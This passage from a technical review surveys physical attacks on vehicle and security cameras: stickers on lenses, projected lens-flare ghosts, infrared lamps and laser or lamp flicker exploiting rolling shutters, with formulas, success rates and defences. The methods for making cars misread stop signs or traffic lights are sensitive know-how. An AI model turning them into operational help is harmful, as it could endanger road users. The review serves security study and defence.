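Targeted success averaged about 52 per cent, well above the simulated rates for six dots. Printing and filming are unlikely to have made the dots stronger, so the two tests probably differ in difficulty. The simulation covered many different keyboards, while each video showed one object, so its 1,000 frames are far from independent trials. Li and colleagues also give no results for the same videos without a sticker. Classifying a keyboard as "space bar" is a doubtful success, since every keyboard has one. The street sign classified as a guitar pick is the best evidence that the chosen dots, and not just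 a dirty lens, steered the classifier.

### Imitating rain, snow and hail

Dots in six bright colours look odd to anyone who inspects the lens. Later researchers tried to make the pattern pass for weather.

Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) drew the three fixed masks in *fakeWeather* after looking at photographs taken through wet and snowy lenses. The rain mask has small clusters of pale grey pixels concentrated in the bottom corners. The snow mask is a grid of single white pixels, densest across the middle, and the hail mask has scattered clumps of eight pixels. The attacker must know the image size but needs no access to the model or its outputs. The masks therefore count as random faults in this report, although people designed them.

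The tests were purely digital, on 200 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The rain, snow and hail masks had success rates of 67, 79.5 and 78.5 per cent against a ResNet. Against CapsNet, a network designed to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, the rates were 36, 30 and 63 per cent. These rates count every wrong answer, including those the model would give without a mask. CapsNet got about 20 per cent of clean pictures wrong, so the snow mask added only about 10 points.

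An earlier attack that changes the five most damaging pixels in each picture fooled the ResNet 79 per cent of the time. The snow mask, by its published recipe, whitens about 150 of the 1,024 pixels to reach the same rate. The mask's hard-edged single pixels also look nothing like the broad, soft patch that a speck on a real lens produces.

*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) simulates raindrops in a way that is closer to their real optics. Each drop is a circle joined to an oval, which blurs the scene and bends it like a fish-eye lens without adding colour. To place the drops, the program first uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's decision. It then tries random positions within those parts and keeps the ones that lower accuracy most.

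On images from ten classes that the classifier VGG-19 had all labelled correctly, 10 drops cut accuracy to 72 per cent and 40 drops cut it to 39 per cent. Larger drops did more damage. With 20 drops, accuracy fell from 59 to 37 per cent when the radius rose from 10 to 15 pixels. Forty drops left 60 per cent of parrots correctly labelled but only 4 per cent of Walker hounds, which VGG-19 has to distinguish from more than a hundred other dog breeds. Adding drops also made the attack easier to notice, with structural similarity to the clean picture falling from 0.89 at 10 drops to 0.69 at 40.

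Guesmi and colleagues also compared optimised dot positions with random ones. One random layout reduced the classifier's accuracy by 3 points, a second, poorly chosen one by 23, and the optimised layout by 60. The 3-point figure comes from a single layout, though, and the 23-point drop shows how much unplanned layouts can differ.

The drops were meant to be printed on a translucent sticker, but all the reported figures come from simulated images. Printed drops might not work well, because a real drop blurs the scene by bending light, whereas ink on a film mostly tints or blocks it.

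### Hiding stop signs from a detector

In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) took on the harder task of designing a sticker that made a detector miss every stop sign while it still found cars, people and traffic lights. They used eight blurry ovals, whose positions, radii, slants and colours were set by 64 adjustable numbers. Their objective gave the most weight to lowering the detector's confidence in stop signs, and smaller weights to making the box's position inaccurate, preserving detection of other classes and keeping the colours printable.

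In simulation, the patch lowered the AP of the detector YOLOv5 on stop signs from 95.17 to 52.7 per cent. AP on the other classes fell from 100 to 82.69 per cent, but the starting score means little because YOLOv5 had produced the reference labels. The same patch also worked on two detectors not used to design it, cutting stop-sign AP from 81.54 to 57.36 per cent on YOLOv2 and from 94.31 to 54.53 per cent on Faster R-CNN. Patches with more ovals hid more stop signs but also more objects of other classes.

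The researchers then printed the patch, stuck it on a webcam and filmed driving videos playing on a computer screen. These are the shares of objects that the detector missed, in per cent:

| Film on the lens | Stop signs | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27 | 21.54 |
| Random ovals | 20.57 | 19.27 |
| Plain red | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| Plain cyan | 98.9 | 81.6 |

Optimised ovals caused twice as many missed stop signs as random ovals and barely changed the detection of other objects. Random ovals still hid about a fifth of all objects. With the optimised patch, the detector usually found the sign eventually, but so late that a car would have had little time to react.

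*Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) presents a later attack on detectors that does not require knowledge of the model's inner workings. It describes a translucent patch by only its position, colour, width and transparency.

### Why not simply cover the lens?

All these attacks require access to the camera, and Zolfi and colleagues suggest the supply chain as one way to get it. But someone with that access could also defeat any classifier by covering the lens with tape, without computing a dot pattern.

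The optimised patch targeted stop signs, and nearly four fifths of the other objects were still detected. A driver watching the screen would see an ordinary street without its stop sign. The usual objection, that people notice a covered camera, applies better to the plain coloured films. They hid more than 80 per cent of all objects, much as a blocked lens would, and a display that shows an empty road in heavy traffic invites a check.

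Cars may not reliably notice an impaired camera. When Zolfi and colleagues put a plain cyan film on the front camera of a Tesla Model X, the driver-assistance system went on reading traffic lights and displayed a red one as green. In March 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, escalated an investigation covering 3.2 million Teslas, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). The agency was concerned that the cars' software had failed to detect glare, dust and similar obstructions, or had warned drivers only immediately before a crash. It was still gathering evidence in July, when it asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation does not involve tampering, but if ordinary dust can go undetected, an attacker may not need a carefully designed sticker, and the reply becomes less convincing.

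Unlike dirt, a sticker also shows an inspector that somebody tampered with the lens. He and colleagues chose scratches for this reason, noting that a printed sticker "has no benign cover story." The weather patterns are meant to look natural in the image, but an inspector could still find the film on the lens.

### Detecting and removing dirt

Carmakers already want cameras that can recognise a dirty lens, and the same software might detect a sticker. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) used 5,000 public images from WoodScape, a dataset from the car-parts maker Valeo, to train networks to label each pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. "Transparent" covers areas where colours shift or objects blur but lines stay intact, as behind a little dust. A faint printed dot would probably count as transparent.

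Beránek and colleagues' best network in the main comparison labelled 94.0 per cent of pixels correctly. But only about 12 per cent of the dataset's pixels are transparent, so a network that missed every one of them could still score 88 per cent. They also found 685 images with plainly wrong annotations and about 1,375 in which annotators had distinguished transparent from semi-transparent areas inconsistently. The original split put frames from the same scene into both the training and test sets, which they corrected. They didn't test stickers, and an attacker who can optimise dots against a classifier could try to optimise them against the dirt detector as well.

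Cleaning up the image in software is less promising. Guesmi and colleagues propose using a network to remove the drops before classification, and adversarial training on many kinds of simulated rain, but they report no test of either. He and colleagues tested comparable defences against their scratches. Removing flare weakened the attack but risked erasing real parts of the scene, general image enhancement sometimes made the attack stronger, and a new search defeated the adversarially trained model. A second camera didn't protect the system either. With one lens of a commercial stereo pair scratched, the system reported a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away. He and colleagues conclude that a defence probably has to inspect the optics directly.

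Engineers also try to keep the glass clean. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a system that uses air pressure to reduce the effect of rain on car cameras, and reviews alternatives such as water-repellent coatings and a device that shakes droplets off with ultrasound. An air jet would not remove a glued film, but it could help detect one, since real raindrops should move or vanish when the air hits them and printed ones would stay in place.

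## Projected light that causes lens flare

Light can disturb a camera from a distance, whereas a sticker or a scratch requires somebody to reach it. The crudest method is to blind the camera. In 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, shone lasers and LEDs at a driver-assistance camera from up to two metres away. A camera copes with bright light by shortening the exposure or amplifying the sensor signal less. Once it can reduce neither any further, the picture is overexposed and objects vanish. In the strongest test, a laser hid part of a checkerboard behind the glare. They measured the change in the picture's brightness, not the output of any recognition software, so we don't know what the system would have missed.

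In *GhostImage*, presented at the security conference RAID, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) tried to put a chosen pattern into the images of a working camera rather than blind it, which is easy to notice. They attacked image classifiers, mainly one that reads road signs.

### Ghosts and automatic exposure

A projector pointed at a camera can't lay a picture over a stop sign without standing in front of the sign and hiding it. Man and colleagues showed mathematically that adding another lens doesn't solve this, so they used lens flare.

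The reflections between the lens elements leave pale patches, called ghosts, in the shape of the lens opening. Man and colleagues moved a flashlight around in front of a camera and found a simple rule for where each ghost appears:

ghost = centre − (lamp − centre) / r

A ghost appears on the opposite side of the picture's centre from the lamp. The lamp's distance from the centre divided by the ghost's distance is a constant, r, for each ghost. If the centre is at pixel column 640, the lamp at column 1,040 and r = 2, the ghost appears at column 440. The lamp can be outside the picture, so a projector at the kerb can put a ghost on a sign without blocking the camera's view of it.

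A bulb produces a ghost of a single colour. A projector emits many beams of different colours, and several of them enter the same ghost, so the ghost contains a coarse picture.

Automatic exposure strengthens the effect. When the projector adds light, the camera darkens the whole picture by a factor of

g = E / (E + I)

where E is the ordinary light reaching the camera and I is the light from the projector. If the two are equal, the sign drops to half its brightness. If the projector's light is three times as strong, the sign drops to a quarter. The ghost is dimmed by the same factor, but its own light grows with I, so its brightness is proportional to I × E / (E + I). Going from equal light to three times as much makes the ghost half as bright again while the sign loses half of what was left.

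Automatic exposure is also a weakness without any ghosts. According to *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, a camera typically needs one to six seconds to settle after a burst of light, and the vehicle can't detect objects in the meantime. An attacker who keeps switching the light on and off can stop it from settling, unlike a tunnel exit, where the light changes more gradually. (Much faster pulses, which put stripes across the picture, exploit the rolling shutter instead.)

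### From projector to pixel

The pattern that reaches the sensor is small because only a narrow part of the projector's beam enters the lens. The beam spreads out with distance, so the number of projector pixels in the pattern falls with the square of the distance. The pattern is also dim because little light reflects between the lens elements to reach the sensor, and the projector and camera both distort its colours.

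Man and colleagues first tried an attack that needed no knowledge of the classifier. They shrank a picture of the sign they wanted the classifier to output to the resolution of the ghost and projected it. For the stronger attack, they assumed full knowledge of the classifier and searched for a pattern that would still fool it after all these distortions.

To do this they built a model of the whole path, treating the camera as a black box. They measured how much light reached the camera at different projector outputs and how far the rest of the picture darkened. They then projected 100 random colours against a dark background and fitted a 3 by 3 matrix that converts the projected colour into the recorded one. With their published matrix, white light with red, green and blue values of (1, 1, 1) comes out as (0.6, 0.5, 0.8), which is bluish. The prediction for each pixel is

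recorded pixel = g × (ghost light + scene pixel)

The search then adjusts the pattern to raise the target label's score above all others, while keeping the pattern weak to save projector power. A projector can only add light, so the program heavily penalises negative values. The recorded colours also fluctuate from shot to shot, so the program averages the classifier's scores over many simulated shots with random noise. The model leaves out blur, but its predictions matched the recorded ghosts much more closely than the original patterns did.

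### Success by distance

The road-sign classifier distinguished eight kinds of sign and got 96 per cent of ordinary test pictures right. Man and colleagues distinguish creating an object, where the ghost falls on an empty background and the classifier should report a sign that isn't there, from altering one, where the ghost covers a real sign. Both attacks were targeted. These are the success rates, in per cent, when they projected shrunken pictures without optimising them:

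| Distance | Pattern | Creating, simulated | Creating, filmed | Altering, simulated | Altering, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 | 98 | 41 | 95 | 33 |
| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 98 | 36 | 88 | 33 |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 80 | 34 | 67 | 34 |
| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 36 | 15 | 28 | 10 |
| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 14 | 10 | 13 | 0 |

The results in the simulated columns come from adding the two pictures together. The gap between these and the filmed columns shows how much the projector and camera degrade the pattern. At five metres the attack no longer worked, because its success rate was no better than the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing at random among eight labels.

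The patterns also shrink more than the change in distance explains. If the number of pixels falls with the square of the distance, a 32 by 32 pattern at one metre should be about 6 by 6 at five metres, not 2 by 2. Part of the decline may therefore come from the choice of test patterns.

Optimising the pattern made the attack much more successful. In simulation, creating a sign then worked every time at every distance. On camera, it worked every time at one metre and slightly less often further away. The paper's often-quoted maximum of 100 per cent for targeted attacks comes from a laboratory test with the projector one metre from the lens and an attacker who had full knowledge of the classifier.

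Altering a sign is harder because the real sign still shows through, which biases the classifier towards the right answer, and because the ghost has to line up with the sign. In a simulation with 8-by-8 patterns, 75 per cent of alterations succeeded. For nearly every pair of real and target signs, the attack either always worked or never did. The hardest target was "school", which Man and colleagues attributed to that sign's unusual colour and shape.

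### Outdoors, and with other cameras

For the outdoor test, the researchers put the camera on the bonnet of a car near a junction and the projector on the kerb, about four metres away. The attack never worked at noon. On average, it changed the label as intended in 51 per cent of attempts at dusk and 43 per cent at night, but turning "stop" into "yield" worked every time at both dusk and night. The average rates were about 30 per cent lower than in the laboratory at the same distance, partly because the researchers reused the laboratory's model of the light path.

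The main camera was built for automated driving. On a second camera with a simpler lens, attempts to create signs succeeded 75 per cent of the time at one metre but only 12.5 per cent at four metres, again the rate expected from guessing. Man and colleagues had not refitted their model for this camera and could not switch on its automatic exposure.

They also tested the attack on a home security camera, and every attempt changed the classifier's label. This attack was untargeted and covered six pictures shown on a monitor. The classifier had no label for "person", so they used items such as sunglasses and a sweatshirt to represent an intruder.

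The researchers tested two further datasets only in simulation. Attacks succeeded more often on CIFAR-10 photographs than on road signs, even though the researchers had trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with a defence against pixel noise. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, targeted attacks almost always succeeded with patterns of 15 by 15 or more, but the success rate dropped sharply at 10 by 10 and below. In untargeted attacks, a single flat colour over the picture changed the label half the time, and a 3 by 3 pattern always did.

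### What the attacker still has to manage

Man and colleagues concede that the ghost must overlap the object almost completely. If the camera is on a moving car, the attacker has to track the camera precisely, or the ghost will land on the sign only occasionally. They cite earlier work on tracking cameras but did not attack a moving one.

The attacker also needs to know the camera, and the simplest way is to buy the same model and measure it. An imperfect match reduces the success rate, as happened with the second camera. The optimised attack requires the classifier's weights as well. Man and colleagues suggest that patterns made for one classifier would transfer to others, but they report no test of this.

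The attack's most important limitation may be its reliance on the detector. In a car, a detector first decides which parts of the picture to pass to the classifier, and it may not pick out the ghost. In the experiments, the researchers cropped the ghost themselves. They argue that an attacker could design a pattern that also triggers the detector, but they show only one example, in which YOLOv3 detected a projected stop sign, so the success rate is unknown. Eykholt and colleagues' stickered stop sign attack worked less well when a program did the cropping, which suggests that the projected-light attack could also become considerably less effective.

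The researchers also argue that a few altered frames could be enough to make a vehicle act wrongly. However, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes an earlier study in which attacks that made a component miss more than 70 per cent of objects could still have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

### Finding the ghost

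A lens hood blocks stray light but narrows the camera's view, and no lens is free of flare. Adversarial training against pixel noise offers little protection because a ghost can be as bright as the projector allows. In 2020 Man and colleagues were working on software to detect ghosts, but they expected this to be difficult because ghosts are transparent and ordinary flare is so common that false alarms are inevitable.

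Three years later, Man, Li and Gerdes (2023) proposed a way to detect these attacks in *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures*. Their program checks whether a ghost overlaps a detected object, which is easier than judging whether the ghost is malicious. Harmless flare can also overlap an object, so the program also checks whether what the camera records is consistent across space and time. Its worst equal error rate in their tests was 5 per cent, meaning that it missed 5 per cent of attacks and raised a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless cases. Because attacks are rare, nearly all its alarms on a real road would be false, so a car could sensibly respond by consulting another sensor but not by braking.

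*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes a related defence that checks an object's label against its movement instead of looking for ghosts. Driving software normally predicts the label and the movement separately. The check should expose a car that the classifier calls a person, whatever caused the error. It is less likely to help when a stop sign is misclassified as a yield sign, because neither moves.

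### Flashlights, heat lamps and infrared

Later attacks have worked with much simpler light than a projected picture. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a steady flashlight at the roadside. The models they attacked, which are not classifiers, draw a map of the road from a car's cameras and tend to draw roads as symmetrical. Even without interference, two of them drew 31 and 60 of 100 forks and merges that way.

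Lou and colleagues simulated the flashlight's flare and searched for the position that best exploited this tendency. In a test with a real vehicle, a flashlight at a random position slightly distorted the map of a fork, while one at the optimised position made the fork appear as a straight road. The model mapped a symmetrical scene correctly with the flashlight in either position. The light carried no pattern, so the attack depended on where the flashlight was placed.

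Thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, have similar versions of the two weaknesses that GhostImage exploits. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that ghosts in their lenses keep the shape of the heat source, so a suitably shaped source can create a false pedestrian. A heat lamp can also disrupt the automatic contrast adjustment so that real pedestrians fade into the background. In tests on detectors, some of which combined thermal and ordinary cameras, the contrast fault cut average precision for pedestrians by up to 50 per cent. A change to the signal processing reduced that loss to 4 per cent.

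Man and colleagues had ruled out infrared light because a filter removes it easily, but some cameras have no such filter. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* by placing a fast-spinning bar of near-infrared lamps in front of road signs. People saw an almost transparent blur, while the camera recorded a bright magenta shape. The researchers chose the shape's position by simulation, without using the classifiers' weights, and counted any wrong label as a success.

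With a stop sign, one of the two classifiers used to choose the position failed in at least 99.7 per cent of frames at every distance from 5 to 20 metres. Of ten other models (eight classifiers and two detectors), seven made no errors at 5 metres, but eight failed in every frame at 20 metres. One of the eight that failed also made errors at 20 metres with the lamps off. When the researchers deliberately put the display in a poor position, the two classifiers used to choose the original one failed in no more than about 5 per cent of frames at 5 and 10 metres. In a car moving at up to 10 kilometres an hour in an indoor car park, seven classifiers misread a speed-limit sign in 23 to 98 per cent of frames. The attack does not work in bright daylight, because the exposure is then too short to capture a full turn of the bar.

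Adding an infrared filter to the same camera removed the effect completely. Kühr and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for the magenta fringe around overexposed areas. It detected 55 to 99 per cent of attacked pictures, depending on the test, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean ones. The program has to be adapted to each type of sensor.

Carmakers may still have reasons to leave the filter out. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) cites the cost of fitting one to every camera and the value of infrared for detecting lane markings. The experimenters also tried covering a sign with infrared-absorbing film, but this made the sign considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

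## Flickering light and the rolling shutter

The ghost attack needed a projector to send a small picture into the lens, but a lamp that only changes in brightness can also put a pattern into a photograph through the camera's rolling shutter. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) used this effect in *Invisible Perturbations* to make an image classifier mislabel an object that looked normally lit to people nearby. Later researchers used flickering light to attack detectors, traffic-light readers and traffic-sign classifiers.

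### How flicker becomes stripes

In a rolling-shutter camera, every row of the sensor collects light for the same length of time, but each row starts slightly later than the one above it. If the lamp's brightness changes during those delays, different rows collect different amounts of light. Sayles and colleagues describe the result with a short formula:

pixel = ambient part + attacker's part × g(row)

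The ambient part is what the pixel would record without the attacker's lamp. The attacker's part is what the lamp would add if it stayed at full power throughout the exposure. g(row) is the lamp's average brightness during that row's exposure, from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). It is the same for every pixel in a row, so the attacker can draw only horizontal stripes. The formula applies separately to red, green and blue, so the stripes can have different colours.

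Suppose each row starts its exposure 10 microseconds after the previous one, and the attacker's lamp flickers 1,000 times a second and is on for half of each cycle. A cycle lasts 1,000 microseconds, so the stripes repeat every 100 rows. If the exposure lasts 100 microseconds, 40 of every 100 rows get the lamp's full light, 40 get none, and 20 fall in the soft edges between. If ambient light contributes 60 to each pixel's value and the lamp adds up to 120, the values range from 60 to 180.

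If the exposure lasts 1,000 microseconds, every row collects light over exactly one full cycle, so g is 0.5 everywhere, every pixel has the value 120, and the stripes disappear. At 1,500 microseconds the stripes return, but g varies only between a third and two thirds, so the values run from 100 to 140. Stripes are therefore strong in short exposures and mostly average out in long ones.

Ordinary lighting does the same thing by accident. Lamps on mains power brighten and dim 100 or 120 times a second, and with a short exposure they leave bands across the picture. *BurstDeflicker* (2025), a collection of 4,000 real photographs with such bands, notes that they also harm object detection and tracking. *VDFP* (2026) describes similar bands in phone videos of OLED screens, which often control brightness by switching on and off very quickly. Both kinds of banding are random faults in this report's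 terms.

### Lighting an object with a programmed lamp

Sayles and colleagues attacked ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier, with full knowledge of the model. They photographed an object in ordinary light and again with their lamps at full power, then subtracted the first picture from the second to get the attacker's part of the formula. A program then searched for the brightness of each colour at each moment that would best push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. With their phone camera and a short exposure, the program had roughly 770 numbers to adjust, many more than for the lens sticker but far fewer than for pixel noise.

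The attacker doesn't know when somebody will take the picture, so the stripes could start at any height in it. At every step of the search, the program therefore shifts the stripes down by a random number of rows, wrapping rows from the bottom around to the top. It also flips, rotates and enlarges the picture at random to account for different viewpoints.

Colour needs similar treatment because red, green and blue lamps differ in strength, red light also registers a little in the green and blue channels, and the camera applies its own colour correction. The researchers measured these effects roughly and had the program distort each colour channel at random within the measured range.

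This averaging failed when room light varied widely, because the search no longer converged. Sayles and colleagues instead prepared separate signals for different light levels and exposure times, which an attacker could switch between on the spot.

Stripes can't make a classifier mistake any object for any other, so an attacker has to choose the wrong label from a short list. To find feasible targets, the researchers ran a short untargeted search and then picked ten of the labels the classifier favoured, all far from the true one in meaning. In simulation, the attack made the classifier label a coffee mug "perfume" 99 per cent of the time, but a rifle "binoculars" only 35 per cent of the time.

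The physical test used a real mug, lit with the attack signal and photographed from various angles with a phone. The classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 84 per cent of 167 photographs at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72 per cent of 194 photographs at 1/750. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. In photographs taken under similar conditions without the attack signal, the classifier always recognised the object.

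The lamps also have to be bright compared with the other light in the room, so Sayles and colleagues expect the attack to suit dim or controlled indoor settings. They give the example of a hacked smart bulb that helps someone evade a doorbell camera. However, a camera on automatic settings lengthens its exposure in dim light, which weakens the stripes. The researchers set the exposure themselves, but an attacker would need lamps bright enough to keep it short.

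### Lasers aimed at the camera

Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, removed the need for the attacker to control the lighting around the object by pointing a rapidly switched laser straight at the camera. The laser produced stripes in all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, from cheap home cameras to an iPhone. An eighth camera, whose global shutter exposes all rows together, showed no stripes.

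The height of a stripe is approximately

rows affected = (exposure time + flash time) / delay between rows

With a delay of 10 microseconds between rows, an exposure of 200 microseconds and a flash of 100 microseconds, the stripe covers 30 rows. Even an extremely short flash covers about 20, because every row collecting light at that moment records it. At dusk, an exposure might last 10,000 microseconds, so one flash would affect about 1,000 rows. Köhler and colleagues therefore expect the attack to lose its fine stripes in dim light. Their more exact version of the formula closely matched the stripes they recorded on a webcam and a surveillance camera.

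They used simulation to measure how much the attack disrupted detectors. They recorded stripes in a dark enclosure and laid them over frames from BDD100K and from VIRAT, a collection of surveillance videos, producing about 7 million altered frames. They counted an object as hidden if no box in the altered frame overlapped its original box by more than half. The original boxes came from the detector itself, so the test measures how much the stripes changed its output, not how many real objects it missed.

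For the same total amount of laser light, many thin stripes hid more objects than a few thick ones. The stripes hid up to 90 per cent of objects from the fast detector SSD and up to 65 per cent from the slower Faster R-CNN, although the paper's abstract and conclusion give 75 per cent as the maximum. The attacker can't see the camera's video, so the stripes landed at random heights. The researchers chose only how often and how long the laser flashed, a much cruder search than the one for the coffee mug.

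Stripe attacks are also harder to detect than blinding attacks. Köhler and colleagues tested a simple detector that compares each frame with the one before. In one setting, with the threshold high enough to avoid any false alarms, it caught every blinding attack but only 6.55 per cent of the stripe attacks.

They then tested a complete driving program in a simulator, with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing in front of the car. These are the shares of runs that ended in a collision, in per cent:

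| Scene | Detector | Without stripes | With stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | SSD | 5 | 67 |
| Pedestrian | Faster R-CNN | 5 | 47 |
| Cyclist | SSD | 15 | 65 |
| Cyclist | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 97 |

Faster R-CNN lost fewer objects than SSD on the recorded videos but did worse with the cyclist. The simulated car used its laser scanner only to work out its own position, so it relied on the camera alone to detect the person in the road.

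### Changing the colour of a traffic light

A laser stripe can also add a colour where it helps the attacker. In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used one to make a traffic-light recognition system confuse red and green. Their main target was the system in Apollo, Baidu's open driving platform, in which a detector finds the traffic light and a classifier labels it red, yellow, green or off.

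The stripe has to fool the classifier without hiding the light from the detector. Yan and colleagues found that a stripe covering the whole traffic light barely affected detection. A stripe over only part of the light sharply lowered the detector's confidence, probably because it broke up the light's outline.

The model of the stripe adds the laser's contribution to each colour channel, up to the maximum of 255. For example, if a red lamp has red, green and blue values of (200, 30, 30) and the laser adds (0, 220, 20), the result is (200, 250, 50), a yellowish green. The laser can't remove the red light already there, so the new colour is a mixture, and a slightly different laser strength can change the classifier's answer.

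In simulated attacks on pictures from BDD100K, the researchers searched for the best laser strength for each traffic light. This caused 18.2 per cent of the red lights to be read as green and 34.4 per cent of the green lights to be read as red. With a single strength for all the pictures, the rates were 14.5 and 26.8 per cent, so adjusting it to each light added 3.7 and 7.6 percentage points.

In tests with real lasers, five cameras and two recognition systems, the attack's highest average success rates were 30 per cent for getting a red light recognised as green and 86.25 per cent for getting a green light recognised as red. The first error is more dangerous because it could send a car into crossing traffic. In a practical test, the attack worked in successive frames against a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away.

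### Holding the stripes still on a road sign

A car takes many pictures of each sign it passes, so one misread frame may not matter. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes GhostStripe, an attack designed to produce the same wrong label in frame after frame. It returns to the earlier method of lighting the object, here a road sign, with flickering lamps. The attack targets the classifier that reads the sign, and the detector that finds the sign kept working normally.

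The stripes tend to roll through the picture. If the light pattern repeats every 33.0 milliseconds and the camera starts a new frame every 33.3, each frame begins 0.3 milliseconds later in the pattern. With 10 microseconds between rows, the stripes move by 30 rows per frame. The sign also grows and shifts in the picture as the car approaches, so even stationary stripes would fall on different parts of the sign.

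The first version of GhostStripe repeats its light pattern at the camera's frame rate and tracks the approaching car so that the pattern can grow with the sign in the image. The stripes stay still, but the attacker can't predict their height, so the attack is untargeted. The second version adds a sensor inside the victim's car that detects when each frame begins. This lets the attacker place the stripes exactly and choose the wrong label, but it requires access to the car beforehand, which Guo and colleagues suggest a dishonest garage could provide.

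In the road test, a car drove past a stop sign at about 10 kilometres an hour on partly cloudy days, with a camera from Apollo's reference design behind the windscreen. Random coloured stripes almost never changed the label. Optimised stripes without timing control, essentially the method of Sayles and colleagues, made the classifier mislabel an average of 54.5 per cent of frames. But the label kept changing, and the most common wrong label appeared in only 22.4 per cent.

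The first version of GhostStripe raised the average error to 81.5 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and 73.4 per cent when the attacker could only query it. The most common wrong label appeared in about half the frames. The second version made the classifier label the stop sign "priority road" in 83.2 per cent of frames with full knowledge and 82.4 per cent with queries only. The often-quoted rates of 94 and 97 per cent come from the best single runs of the two versions.

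The attack was less reliable on other signs. In a stationary test, the first version made the classifier misread a "yield" sign 54.8 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and never without that knowledge. Guo and colleagues think the sign's triangular shape makes it harder to disguise. Direct sunlight on the sign also overpowers the light from the lamps.

It is unclear whether a real car would act on the wrong label. The researchers couldn't test this because they knew of no public driving program that responds to the signs it reads. The attack was also weakest when the sign first came into view. At that distance, the second version produced its chosen label in 46.7 per cent of frames, compared with more than 80 per cent within 25 metres. A commercial sign reader that keeps signs in memory might therefore retain a correct early "stop" through the rest of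 the attack.

In a longer journal version, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on a second classifier and a second camera. The second classifier misread every frame of the stop sign when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. With the second camera, the attack worked better with longer lenses, because the sign fills more rows and the stripes on it stay distinct.

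### Defences and their costs

A global shutter removes the stripes because a flicker changes the whole frame equally. The light still reaches the sensor, so a laser could blind the camera. Global shutters need extra storage in each pixel or a more expensive type of sensor, and replacing the cameras in existing cars would cost even more.

Another option is to expose the rows in a random order. This would break the attacker's stripes into thin lines scattered over the picture, destroying the designed pattern. It needs a redesigned sensor, and objects moving quickly past the camera would probably look ragged. Guo and colleagues doubt that all carmakers would accept the expense of either change. Yan and colleagues also favour redesigning the rolling shutter.

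Longer exposures can defend against flickering-light attacks without a new sensor, and GhostStripe's targeted attack failed completely at 1/250 of a second. But a car driving at 50 kilometres an hour moves 5.6 centimetres in that time, compared with 1.4 centimetres in 1/1000 of a second, so nearby objects blur. Guo and colleagues note that moving vehicles usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second. In daylight, a longer exposure would also make the picture too bright unless the camera admitted less light.

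Somewhat longer exposures can even help a laser attack. In Köhler and colleagues' simulations, objects disappeared more often at 200 microseconds than at 32, because the camera collected more laser light and the stripes grew taller. Both exposures are very short, and the stripes merge only at much longer ones.

Software can look for the stripes instead. Köhler and colleagues added a small network to the first layers of a detector, which took almost no extra computing time. It distinguished attacked frames from clean ones with at least 98.8 per cent accuracy. But the training and test stripes all came from one surveillance camera, so it is unclear how well the network would work with other cameras.

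In the journal version of GhostStripe, a network that Guo and colleagues trained on simulated stripes caught every simulated attack in the test but only 73.8 per cent of the attacked pictures from the road. A simpler program that looks for sudden colour changes along whole rows caught 95.9 per cent of the road pictures, with false alarms on 1.5 per cent of clean ones. At 30 frames a second, that is about one false alarm every two seconds while a sign is in view.

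When the simpler program finds stripes, a second network redraws the sign without them. The classifier then correctly classified 70.8 per cent of the signs it had previously got wrong. It also classified every clean sign correctly after redrawing, so a false alarm does little harm unless the car alerts the driver each time. Detection and redrawing together took 24.4 milliseconds on the kind of computer used in self-driving cars, which is short enough to fit between two frames.

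Guo and colleagues also consider a second camera or a digital map that lists road signs. GhostStripe targets one camera at a time, so a second camera with different settings would usually read the sign correctly. But some systems give one camera priority. For example, Apollo's traffic-light reader gives priority to the camera with the longer lens, which is the more vulnerable type. Maps can be out of date, especially around roadworks.

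### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many cameras merge two or more exposures of different lengths so that both bright and dark areas come out well. Engineers also use this technique, called temporal high dynamic range (HDR), to reduce the flicker of LED lamps, since at least one exposure is likely to catch the lamp while it is on.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, found that pulsed light can disrupt the merging of exposures. The software assumes that the lighting stays the same during all the exposures, so pulses that fall unevenly across them can make the merged picture too bright or even too dark. Unlike the stripe attacks, this one doesn't depend on the order in which the rows are exposed, and the attacker doesn't need to know the camera's exact timing.

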